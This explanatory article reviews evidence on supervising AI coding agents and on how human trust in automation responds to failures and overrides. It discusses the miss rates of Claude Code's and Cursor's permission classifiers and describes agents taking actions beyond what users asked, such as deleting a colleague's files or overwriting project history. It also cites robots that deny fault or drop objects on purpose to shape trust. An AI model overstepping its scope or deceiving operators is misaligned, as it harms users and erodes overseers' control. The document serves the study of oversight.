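To test directly whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving the prompt was not dangerous.

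The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic then compared their choices with those of a classifier, an AI model that judges whether an action should go ahead. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The other two numbers can be calculated from the totals and disagreements that Anthropic reports.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
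| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only about 5% of the commands the classifier missed. Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the command appeared, so some of the difference may come from testers who clicked quickly and saw more prompts.

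Fatigue within the session explains few of the misses. If the testers had kept refusing 17% of the dangerous commands, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, and still missed 874. Most of them weren't reading closely even at the start. They may have brought the habit from their ordinary work, or seen little reason to be careful when the code wasn't theirs and nothing real could break. Either way, the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would catch a dangerous command in their own projects.

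People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven actions. They had the advantages of few prompts, plain language, and a set of requests in which more than a third deserved refusal, and coding prompts usually lack all three.

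### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where the classifier makes the decisions.

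Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real projects, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to auto or manual mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode to check each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents because the work is more dangerous, even if manual review is the safer method for that work.

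The percentages also depend on which sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which contain a serious accident, and the safety systems flag all ten. If they flag 160 manual sessions in total but 400 in auto mode, the accident rates among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.5%, although the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic would need to publish the flagging rates to rule out this explanation.

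Anthropic tested its own product and benefits when customers let it run longer, but an outside safety company, Apollo Research, did some of the testing. Apollo tried to get harmful actions past the classifier, and Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on these deliberately difficult cases fell from 12% to 7% after changes. The experiment's result is also too lopsided for a modest bias to reverse, so it is good evidence that a classifier is better than inattentive people at stopping obviously dangerous commands.

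### What the classifier misses

Less obvious cases are harder to catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them, so people do catch such actions in their own work.

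In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the agent might do it by overwriting the project's history, which the user had not agreed to.

An independent test found far more errors when requests were vague. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on software maintenance tasks. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and its permission checker approved.

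| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

This is consistent with the 89%, because the experiment used commands that were dangerous whatever the user wanted, while nearly all of these actions broke limits that nobody had given the checker. Each checker also judged its own agent's proposals, so the table can't be used to rank the products.

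A user who reads the prompt has an advantage because they know whose files should be deleted, but telling the agent the permitted scope beforehand works better. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating that scope and repeated the decisions, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of the out-of-scope actions instead of 67%, and blocked 2% of the permitted ones instead of 42%. (The 67% differs from the table because the checker's answers can vary when a decision is repeated.) When the agents redid the maintenance tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

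### How auto mode decides

Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026 and has since extended it to new interactive sessions on its other plans. An action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code checks the user's own rules. A rule can forbid an action, require a prompt or let a narrow kind of command through, such as one particular test. Rules broad enough to let any code run don't count in auto mode, because they would bypass the classifier.
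2. If no rule settles the matter, Claude Code allows most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the working folder. Developers can usually review and undo such edits with version control.
3. The classifier judges nearly everything else. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
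4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets prompts again. Approving the prompted action resumes auto mode.

In Anthropic's published tests, the classifier's quick first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. A slower second pass, which rechecks only the actions flagged by the first, cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. That trade-off is reasonable for ordinary coding but doubtful for live infrastructure, where Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

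The limit of three blocks in a row works like the recloser that stays open after repeated failures. If 0.4% of harmless actions are blocked, independently of each other, the chance that three given harmless actions in a row are all blocked is about 1 in 16 million, so reaching the limit would be strong evidence of a real problem. At the 37% rate that Yang and colleagues found for vague requests, the chance would be about 1 in 20. A user who reaches the limit may therefore be dealing with a persistent agent or with classifier errors, and approving the next action just to get moving again would be a mistake.

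When nobody was available to answer, the early version of auto mode ended the process at either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This avoids wasting a night's work over false blocks, but it also gives a misbehaving agent more attempts, any of which the classifier might miss.

A person who reviewed only the actions the classifier blocks would see fewer prompts and should, in principle, have a much better reason to read each one. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. About 18% of the blocked actions would be dangerous, compared with 0.1% of all actions.

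It is less clear that people respond this way. In a second version of Yan's study, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to participants, including all seven that overstepped. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who reviewed all 18 actions.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions. People can thus use an "ask me" rule to postpone a decision without making it more carefully when the prompt appears.

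### Cursor's version

Cursor, another maker of coding tools, uses a similar system called Auto-review, which is on by default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked.

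| | Claude Code | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier can examine | Mainly the user's messages and the agent's actions | The same kind of context, plus files it opens itself |
| Published block rate | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 4% of all actions it reviews |
| How often work is affected | A block in about 10% of sessions at Gusto | An interruption in about 7% of chats |
| Published miss rate | 11% of planted commands, 17% of 52 real cases | None |

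The block rates measure different things, so the apparent tenfold difference between them isn't a fair comparison. Cursor's 4% includes correct blocks and covers only actions that other rules haven't already settled. The 10% and 7% aren't comparable either, because many blocks lead the agent to try another approach without interrupting anyone.

Cursor's classifier can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it, which addresses the problem of innocent-looking setup commands. The team also ran the same test cases repeatedly. When the results were mixed, such as six allowed and four blocked for the same action, they took this as a sign that their policy was unclear and tightened it. They built their main test set from about 12 hours of their own developers' sessions, reduced to 6,122 labelled examples, and added artificial cases of rare dangers.

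Low block rates show that Auto-review is convenient, but not that it is safe, because a classifier that approved everything would interrupt nobody. Judging safety requires knowing how many dangerous actions get through, and that number is missing.

### How experienced users supervise

Many users had moved away from approving each step before the defaults changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

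Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. That is plausible, but the two groups may differ in other ways. The study covered people who signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have been comfortable with automation from the start. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

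Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Unlike permission prompts, these questions usually require the user to choose between approaches or supply a fact, so a reflexive "yes" doesn't answer them.

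Watching an agent and interrupting it works well when the user can undo a mistake, but not when the agent can do permanent damage in a second or the user is asleep. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about an agent that worked from 10 pm until 5 am, mostly unwatched. Limits on such runs have to be set beforehand. Anthropic warns that an instruction given in conversation, such as not to publish anything yet, can disappear when the software condenses a long session, and recommends a written rule where the user needs a firm guarantee.

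Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require human approval of every action. It has a commercial interest in that position, but the evidence on inattentive approval supports it. The case for requiring approval of irreversible actions is much stronger, and such a rule might need few prompts. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though a model made that estimate and couldn't always see the context. At that rate, an agent would ask for approval about four times in 500 actions. Each prompt could then state in plain language what would be lost, and an employer could occasionally include a harmless fake prompt, as Anthropic did, to check whether people were still reading them.

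## How operators' trust responds to failures and takeovers

Researchers ask people to rate their trust directly, because no one can tell from approval logs whether a user trusts an agent or is just tired of reading prompts. People usually give a rating each time a simulated machine finishes a task. Most of these experiments are small, and in many of them the person can take over from the machine.

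### The pasteurisation plant

In the early 1990s, the psychologists Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, in which participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or run it by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust after each one. On trials 26 and 40, the researchers made a pump respond inaccurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault.

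Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that both brief and continuous faults affected trust over several trials. Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) note in *The More You Know* that trust recovered as the plant kept running without errors. Lee and Moray therefore modelled trust as depending on the previous trial's trust, the plant's output and any new fault.

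Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance.

Participants tended to use the automation when their trust in it was higher than their confidence in their own skill, and to switch to manual control when their self-confidence was higher. Suppose a fault lowers two operators' trust in a pump's controller from 7 to 4. An operator whose self-confidence is 5 will probably switch to manual, while one whose self-confidence is 3 will leave the controller on. If a few bad trials at the controls then lower the first operator's self-confidence to 3, that operator may switch back without regaining any trust in the controller.

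Lee's model combined trust and self-confidence with each person's general bias for or against automation. It accounted for 61% to 86% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. Lee also found that operators checked a controller more often when they distrusted it, so distrust takes up attention even if they never take over.

FORRT's atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's study, *Trust in automation. Part II*, in 2021, and records it as failed. Unlike the original participants, the new ones preferred automatic control, and their trust depended mostly on how dependable the plant seemed, not on faith that it would cope in future. This gives more reason to doubt Muir and Moray's account of what trust consists of than to doubt that faults lower trust, because many later experiments have found the same drop.

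### Gains and losses from moment to moment

Yang and colleagues studied how trust changes when failures are common, which an experiment with only two faults in 60 trials can't show. They gave 75 people a memory test with a computer aid that was wrong 10%, 20% or 30% of the time. In each of 40 trials, a participant saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. The aid then recommended a picture, the participant made a final choice, and the screen showed whether that choice was right. After every trial, participants rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

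| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Trust fell most, by 5.0 points, when bad advice from the aid led people to give up a right answer. It fell by 4.2 points when they would have been wrong anyway, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). There is stronger evidence that the final result affects trust. After bad advice, trust fell by 3.7 points when people ignored it and got the answer right, compared with 5.0 when they followed it (p = 0.01).

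For someone who always knows the right picture and sticks with it, about three successes make up for one failure, so trust rises on average only if the aid is right more than about 76% of the time. The final trust ratings fit this fairly well, averaging 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. The average change after a success or a failure did not depend significantly on how reliable the aid was, so the least reliable aid ended with the lowest trust because it failed more often.

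Two rows of the table describe overrides, in which the participant rejected the aid's advice. Trust fell by 3.7 points when the override was correct and rose by 1.6 when the aid had been right. Participants had only two pictures to choose from, so those who learned that their own answer was wrong could work out that the aid's was right. But an operator who stops a robot usually doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded.

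### When the car hands over control

Sometimes the system initiates the takeover, as when a Level 3 car reaches its limits and prompts the driver to take control. A driver who responds to that prompt intervenes but does not override the car.

Kraus and colleagues ran two driving-simulator experiments, one with 31 people and one with 47. Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7 at many points in a motorway drive. In the first experiment, the car twice asked the driver to take over. In both experiments, the car malfunctioned for some participants, slowing down and stopping at the roadside. The table gives average trust before each event, just after it, and at the next rating after the car had resumed driving.

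| Event | Before | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover request | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Second takeover request | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Malfunction, first experiment | 5.7 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, not explained in advance | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Malfunction, second experiment, explained in advance | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |

Trust recovered fully after the first request and after the malfunctions, but not after the second request. Repeated takeovers may therefore do lasting damage, but the researchers took only one rating after the car resumed driving, and they used a longer questionnaire for it than for the two earlier ratings. Another simulator study, *Trust in automation before and after the experience of take over*, found that people trusted the automation more after a drive with three takeovers than before it. The uneventful driving between takeovers may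 have added more trust than the takeovers removed. It is therefore unclear whether the losses from requested takeovers accumulate.

In the explanation that prevented the dip, participants learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced one such stop in a practice drive. Practice alone probably didn't prevent the dip, because participants in the first experiment had also practised a malfunction, without hearing the reason for it, and their trust still fell. Hearing about the flaw did not significantly lower trust beforehand. The second experiment had only about a dozen people in each group, so the result needs repeating.

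Operators also trust a system more when they get a warning during the event. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people complete four simulated drives. In each drive, the automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and the driver was supposed to notice and slow down. In two of the drives, a message told the driver to brake. Trust averaged 4.66 out of 7 after the drives with a warning and 3.90 after those without. The trust rating included how well people thought they understood the system, which a warning improves directly.

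Over the session, the share of participants who agreed they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% to 28%. Nobody drove without a failure, so using the simulator may itself explain part of that fall. The comparison between warned and unwarned drives doesn't have this problem, because every participant experienced both.

### A robot that people could interrupt

*Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024) studied overrides that people chose to make. Eleven college students supervised a simulated robot that collected items from grocery shelves. Meanwhile, they had to keep a mouse cursor on a moving ball on a second screen. Each student completed 30 easy trials and 30 hard ones, in which an obstacle blocked the robot's direct path to the item.

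The robot asked for help in 10% of the easy trials and 30% of the hard ones, and the student then steered it with a joystick. Otherwise it tried to collect the item alone, and the student could let it continue or take over. When it worked alone, it succeeded 96% of the time in easy trials and 75% in hard ones. Students rated their trust on an 11-point scale after each trial.

| Event | Mean trust, easy trials | Mean trust, hard trials | Mean trust, all trials |
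|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 7.38 | 7.36 | 7.37 |
| Robot asked for help | 7.30 | 6.98 | 7.03 |
| Robot failed | 6.36 | 6.68 | 6.60 |
| Student interrupted | 5.00 | 6.29 | 6.17 |

The students interrupted 9.5% of the time, or roughly 50 or 60 times in the whole experiment. The averages imply that only about five of these interruptions came in easy trials, so the 5.00 is very uncertain.

Most of the interruptions were probably needless. A success earned 3 points, a failure lost 4 and an interruption earned nothing. If the robot fails with probability p, letting it continue earns an average of 3 − 7p points, so interrupting scores better only when p is above 43%. Even in hard trials the robot failed 25% of the time, although a student watching its cameras may sometimes have seen that a failure was likely. Students who interrupted also fell short of the target score for following the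 ball.

These averages show how much people trusted the robot after each event, not how much the event changed their trust. To estimate the change, Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted an equation:

next trust = 0.92 × trust + event effect

| Event | Effect, easy trials | Effect, hard trials |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | +0.76 | +0.78 |
| Robot asked for help | +0.26 | +0.52 |
| Robot failed | −0.38 | −0.43 |
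| Student interrupted | −0.12 | −0.12 |

If a student's trust is 7, multiplying it by 0.92 gives 6.44. Trust then becomes 7.20 after an easy success, 6.32 after an interruption, or 6.01 after a failure in a hard trial. A failure therefore lowers trust more than an interruption does in the equation, even though the average rating was lower after interruptions. Both can be true if the students who interrupted already trusted the robot less.

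Mangalindan and Srivastava conclude that asking for help can repair trust. In their equation, a request raises trust only if trust starts below 6.5 (0.52 divided by 0.08) in a hard trial, or below about 3.3 in an easy one. A student whose trust started at 7 would lose a little either way.

The researchers also tested their model with five new participants, using it to decide when the robot should ask for help. The robot asked in hard trials when it estimated that the person's trust was low or that they had stopped concentrating on the ball. The median score was 65.75, compared with 57 when the robot never asked, and the number of interruptions fell from 23 to 16. Part of that fall is automatic, because a robot that asks for help makes fewer attempts that people can interrupt.

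### Ten overrides in a row

The equation can also show how a long run of overrides might affect trust. Suppose trust starts at 7, the operator overrides the robot ten times in a row, and the robot then completes a series of easy tasks.

| Point in the sequence | Trust |
|---|---|
| Start | 7.0 |
| After 1 override | 6.3 |
| After 5 overrides | 4.1 |
| After 10 overrides | 2.2 |
| After 5 easy successes | 4.7 |
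| After 10 easy successes | 6.3 |
| After 13 easy successes | 7.0 |

This extrapolates beyond the experiment, in which the students made only about five interruptions each, spread over 60 trials. The equation also doesn't keep trust within the scale, so an endless run of overrides would take trust to −1.5.

Most of the fall to 2.2 comes from the lack of successes rather than from the overrides' own effect. In this equation, trust fades unless successes renew it, and a robot that is always interrupted never succeeds. Ten overrides would therefore reduce trust to 3.0 even if their own effect were zero instead of −0.12. The −0.12 is also uncertain, because the model includes random changes in trust that are typically about four times as large, and there were few interruptions to average over.

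A more realistic pattern is one override in every ten trials, with easy successes in between. Trust then settles at about 8.4, compared with 9.5 if the robot succeeds every time. If the tenth trial is a failure instead of an override, trust settles at about 8.1. Overriding the robot therefore leaves the operator with slightly more trust if it would have failed, and less if it would have succeeded.

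If the equation describes real causes, good judgement and high trust can conflict. In a hard trial where the robot has probability p of failing, letting it continue changes trust by an average of 0.78 − 1.21p, while overriding it changes trust by −0.12. Letting it continue is worse for trust only when the chance of failure is above 74%. When that chance is between 43% and 74%, an operator who interrupts gains points on average but loses trust.

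### Explanations, apologies and denials

A system can also try to limit the damage by talking to the operator after a failure. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, tested four kinds of message online and analysed data from 16 people. In each of 60 trials, participants chose whether a robot should deliver medicine in a simulated hospital alone or whether they would steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time. After a failure, it gave one of these messages:

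- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers;
- a long explanation, such as that a smudge had confused its cameras and a staff member had since cleaned the lens;
- an apology with a promise that the mistake wouldn't happen again;
- a denial, such as that someone had given it the wrong room information.

The researchers assumed that each person's trust was either high or low. They inferred the level from people's choices and estimated how likely each event was to change it.

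| Event | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Robot failed and denied fault | 0.88 | 0 |
| Robot failed, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Robot failed, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Robot failed, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Person delivered manually | 0.14 | 0 |

Denials preserved high trust best, probably because they shifted the blame. The long explanation restored lost trust best, perhaps because it described a repair, but it did so only half as often as a success did. The differences between messages are uncertain because each message followed at most about 60 failures, even if participants sent the robot every time. Since every failure came with a message, the study can't show whether any message worked better than no message.

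Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials that deceive people. The other messages raise a similar problem. In the long explanations and the apologies, the robot promised to improve, but it went on failing a quarter of the time. A message that increases people's trust in a system without making the system more reliable can leave that trust less well calibrated.

In this experiment, participants were right to have low trust in the robot. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average. A manual delivery always earned 30. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to be the better choice, leaving aside the time and effort of steering. A message that persuaded people to send the robot again would have lowered their average score.

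Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, give a more extreme example of excessive trust. They simulated a table-clearing robot that broke wine glasses in 90% of its attempts to pick them up. If the person seemed to trust it, the robot did best by deliberately dropping sealed water bottles first, so that the person would step in before it reached the glass. A robot designed to maximize trust scored worse.

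### Whether overriding lowers trust or low trust causes overriding

The delivery study's model estimated that choosing manual control moved a person from high to low trust with probability 0.86. The model could produce a high figure even if taking over had no effect on trust. In the high-trust state, people sent the robot on every simple delivery and on 91% of complex ones, so a manual delivery is nearly always a sign that trust is already low. If someone loses trust for another reason and then makes several deliveries by hand, the model is likely to place the drop in trust at the first of them.

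The figure is also implausible as a measure of causal effect. In the model, manual delivery damages trust far more than a failure does, even though a failure shows that the robot makes mistakes and a manual delivery reveals nothing new about it. Failures moved people from high to low trust with a probability of at most 0.33. Mangalindan and colleagues think that choosing manual control probably reflects low trust, though they also suggest that the choice lowers trust further.

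Differences between people can create the same illusion. Suppose one student's trust is always 8 and another's is always 5. Over 60 trials each, the trusting student interrupts twice and the wary one eight times. The average rating is then 5.6 after an interruption and about 6.6 after other trials, even though no interruption changed either student's trust.

Evidence suggests that people differ in how quickly they lose and regain trust. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) studied 51 people supervising a simulated search for survivors. About a third lost trust quickly and regained it slowly, 8% did the reverse, and the rest were more balanced.

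People can also come to differ more in how much they rely on automation as they gain experience with it. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 people use an aid that warned of threats and whose alarms were right 70% of the time. Over 100 trials, participants on average became more willing to act on an alarm without checking it. But by the last quarter, 16 of them almost always did so and 15 almost never did, so the group's average described few of them.

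Several results suggest that low trust leads to overrides. In Mangalindan and Srivastava's 2024 experiment, a student who followed the ball about as well as average had an estimated chance of interrupting a hard task of about 11% at a trust of 7 and 24% at a trust of 2.2. In easy tasks, the chance was near 1% at both levels. These estimates are based on students' observed choices, so they could also reflect differences between students.

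Chen and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they controlled what people saw before the risky step. In their online experiment with 201 people, the robot never failed. For one group it started with the wine glass, and for the other it cleared the water bottles first and left the glass until last. People who had watched it handle the bottles intervened 31% less often when it reached for the glass and 54% less often when it reached for a can of fish. The simplest explanation is that the earlier successes made them more willing to let it try.

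Evidence that overriding a system lowers trust in it is much weaker. In a model that Chen and colleagues fitted to trust ratings from 222 other people, trust stayed about the same or fell slightly after an intervention, but clearly fell after a failure. If overriding does lower trust even a little, low trust and overriding could reinforce each other. But none of these experiments isolates the effect of overriding, because people chose whether to override the system.

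An experiment could isolate the effect of taking over on trust by making people take over at random moments, whatever they thought of the robot, and comparing their trust with that of people whose robot carried on. It should also show some of those who took over what the robot would have done. In Yang and colleagues' memory test, people who learned that they had been wrong to reject the aid's advice trusted it more afterwards, so an override may affect trust quite differently when the operator finds out whether it was needed.

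## Whether repeated overrides erode confidence, premise by premise

Random takeovers would test one step of a longer argument, which predicts that people who keep overriding a system will eventually stop using it. The argument has four premises:

1. Operators treat an override as evidence against the system.
2. Operators who trust a system less override it more.
3. An override hides what the system would have done, so operators can't find out that it was needless.
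4. Needless overrides make results worse, and people blame the system for those results.

If all four premises are true, each override lowers confidence and makes further overrides more likely. But confidence will keep falling until the operator abandons the system only if these effects are strong enough to sustain the cycle, and none of the premises guarantees that.

### Whether an override counts against the system

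The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. As Lee and colleagues summarise it in their paper on college admissions, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes gave its forecasts less weight, even when it still did better than the human alternative. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), by Normann, Rulié and colleagues, describes a later forecasting experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which a single visible error made people rely less on an algorithm's advice, while a similar error by a human adviser had little effect.

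Other research has found "algorithm appreciation", in which lay people give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. The two findings are compatible if people expect a lot from a machine at first and trust it much less once they see it fail.

But this research is about errors that people saw. When an operator takes over from a robot, the robot may have been about to succeed. The premise holds only if operators treat their own decision to step in as the robot's mistake, which would count the same evidence twice. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 10% chance that a robot is unreliable, then sees a strange movement that is three times as common in unreliable robots as in reliable ones. The chance rises to 25%, and the operator takes over. If the operator then treats the takeover as a second sign of the same strength, the chance rises to 50% without any new evidence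 about the robot.

A manager who reads about the takeover afterwards didn't see the movement, so the override is new information. How much the manager can learn from it depends on whether operators mostly override real errors, and the evidence on this is mixed. The child-welfare workers in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. But Lee and colleagues also cite work by Sele and Chugunova, in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. An override by monitors like these would be evidence in the system's favour.

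### Whether lower trust brings more overrides

There is better evidence for this premise, including the experiment in which people stopped a robot less often after watching it clear some water bottles. Some robot designers assume it. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) models a supervisor who, as trust rises, watches the robot less and is slower to stop an unexpected action when watching. The robot can use this to plan ahead, doing what the supervisor expects while trust is low, even if that is less efficient, and switching to more efficient plans that might look odd once trust is high.

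This could prevent overrides that happen only because the supervisor is surprised. But the reduction comes partly from the supervisor watching less, and a supervisor who isn't watching can't stop a real error.

People can override a system more often while relying on it more. Experienced Claude Code users do both, so their interruptions are probably not a sign of distrust.

The argument fits judges in Virginia better. Lee and colleagues describe research by Stevenson and Doleac on the risk scores that Virginia introduced for sentencing. Higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, and over time they used the scores less. Distrust may have grown with each exception. But the scores didn't bring the public safety gains their designers expected, so the judges may have had good reason to use them less.

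Even if distrust and overrides reinforce each other, the argument holds only if each extra override leads to at least one more the following week. Below that rate, the cycle dies out. At a rate of 0.5, for example, a bad week with ten extra overrides is followed by five, then two or three, and the total comes to 20. At 1.1, the number grows every week until the operator is overriding everything.

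Mangalindan and Srivastava's experiment with the grocery robot allows a rough estimate of how many further overrides each override causes. In their equation, an override leaves trust 0.9 points lower than a success in a hard trial would have, and this gap shrinks by 8% per trial. Their estimates also imply that each lost point of trust raises the chance of an interruption in a hard trial by about 2.7 percentage points. Over all later trials, each override would therefore lead to about 0.3 more. Ten overrides would become about 14 in total, including those caused by the additional overrides.

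The figure of 0.3 probably favors the argument, because it assumes that the robot would have succeeded every time, that every later trial is hard, and that the link between trust and interruptions is causal. But the study had only 11 participants, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

### What an override hides

Suppose a hospital robot makes 1,000 deliveries a month. The operator takes over in 100 of them, whenever the robot seems about to block a corridor or hit something, and all 100 end safely. The robot would have managed 80 of them alone, but the operator can't know this and remembers 100 rescues. Another nine deliveries fail because the operator doesn't step in.

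An operator who counts every override as a rescue will conclude that the robot fails 109 times in 1,000, when the true number is 29. The next month, the operator is more cautious and overrides the robot 200 times, even though the robot hasn't changed.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 200 |
| Overrides that prevented a failure | 20 | 24 |
| Needless overrides | 80 | 176 |
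| Failures that nobody prevented | 9 | 5 |
| Failure rate if left alone | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Failure rate as the operator sees it | 10.9% | 20.5% |

By the second month, the robot seems to the operator seven times as unreliable as it is. Each override reinforces this low opinion and removes a chance to correct it.

Hidden outcomes can also make people too confident. A manager who reads only the incident reports sees failures fall from nine to five because of the overrides, and may conclude that the robot has improved. The same overrides make the robot look worse than it is to the operator.

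The first month's overrides may still have been worthwhile, because 20% of them prevented a failure, which is above the 17% threshold in the calm-weather example. The extra 100 overrides in the second month are harder to justify, because they prevented only four failures.

Some overrides do reveal whether the system was right. If a judge releases a defendant the algorithm would have detained, the court finds out whether the defendant misses a hearing or is arrested again, but if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what they would have done. The premise is therefore true mainly of overrides that stop something from happening.

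### Overrides that prolonged a price war

Normann and colleagues ran an experiment in which the effect of overrides is unusually clear. Participants used pricing software that followed a fixed rule, so we can work out what would have happened if they had not overridden it.

Participants played in pairs, each as a firm. In each round, both firms chose a whole-number price from 0 to 5, and 60 simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm or split evenly if the prices were equal. No customer would pay more than 4. Two firms that both charge 4 earn 120 each, but a firm that undercuts to 3 takes all the customers and earns 180 for that round.

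The software had played against other algorithms and learned to keep prices high. It starts at 4 and stays there as long as both firms charged 4 in the previous round. If either firm charges anything else, the software charges 1, and it returns to 4 only after both firms have charged 1 in the same round.

One group of 100 people set their own prices, a second could hand all pricing to the software for a whole game, and a third could follow the software's advice or override it in any round. Everyone played five games of many rounds each.

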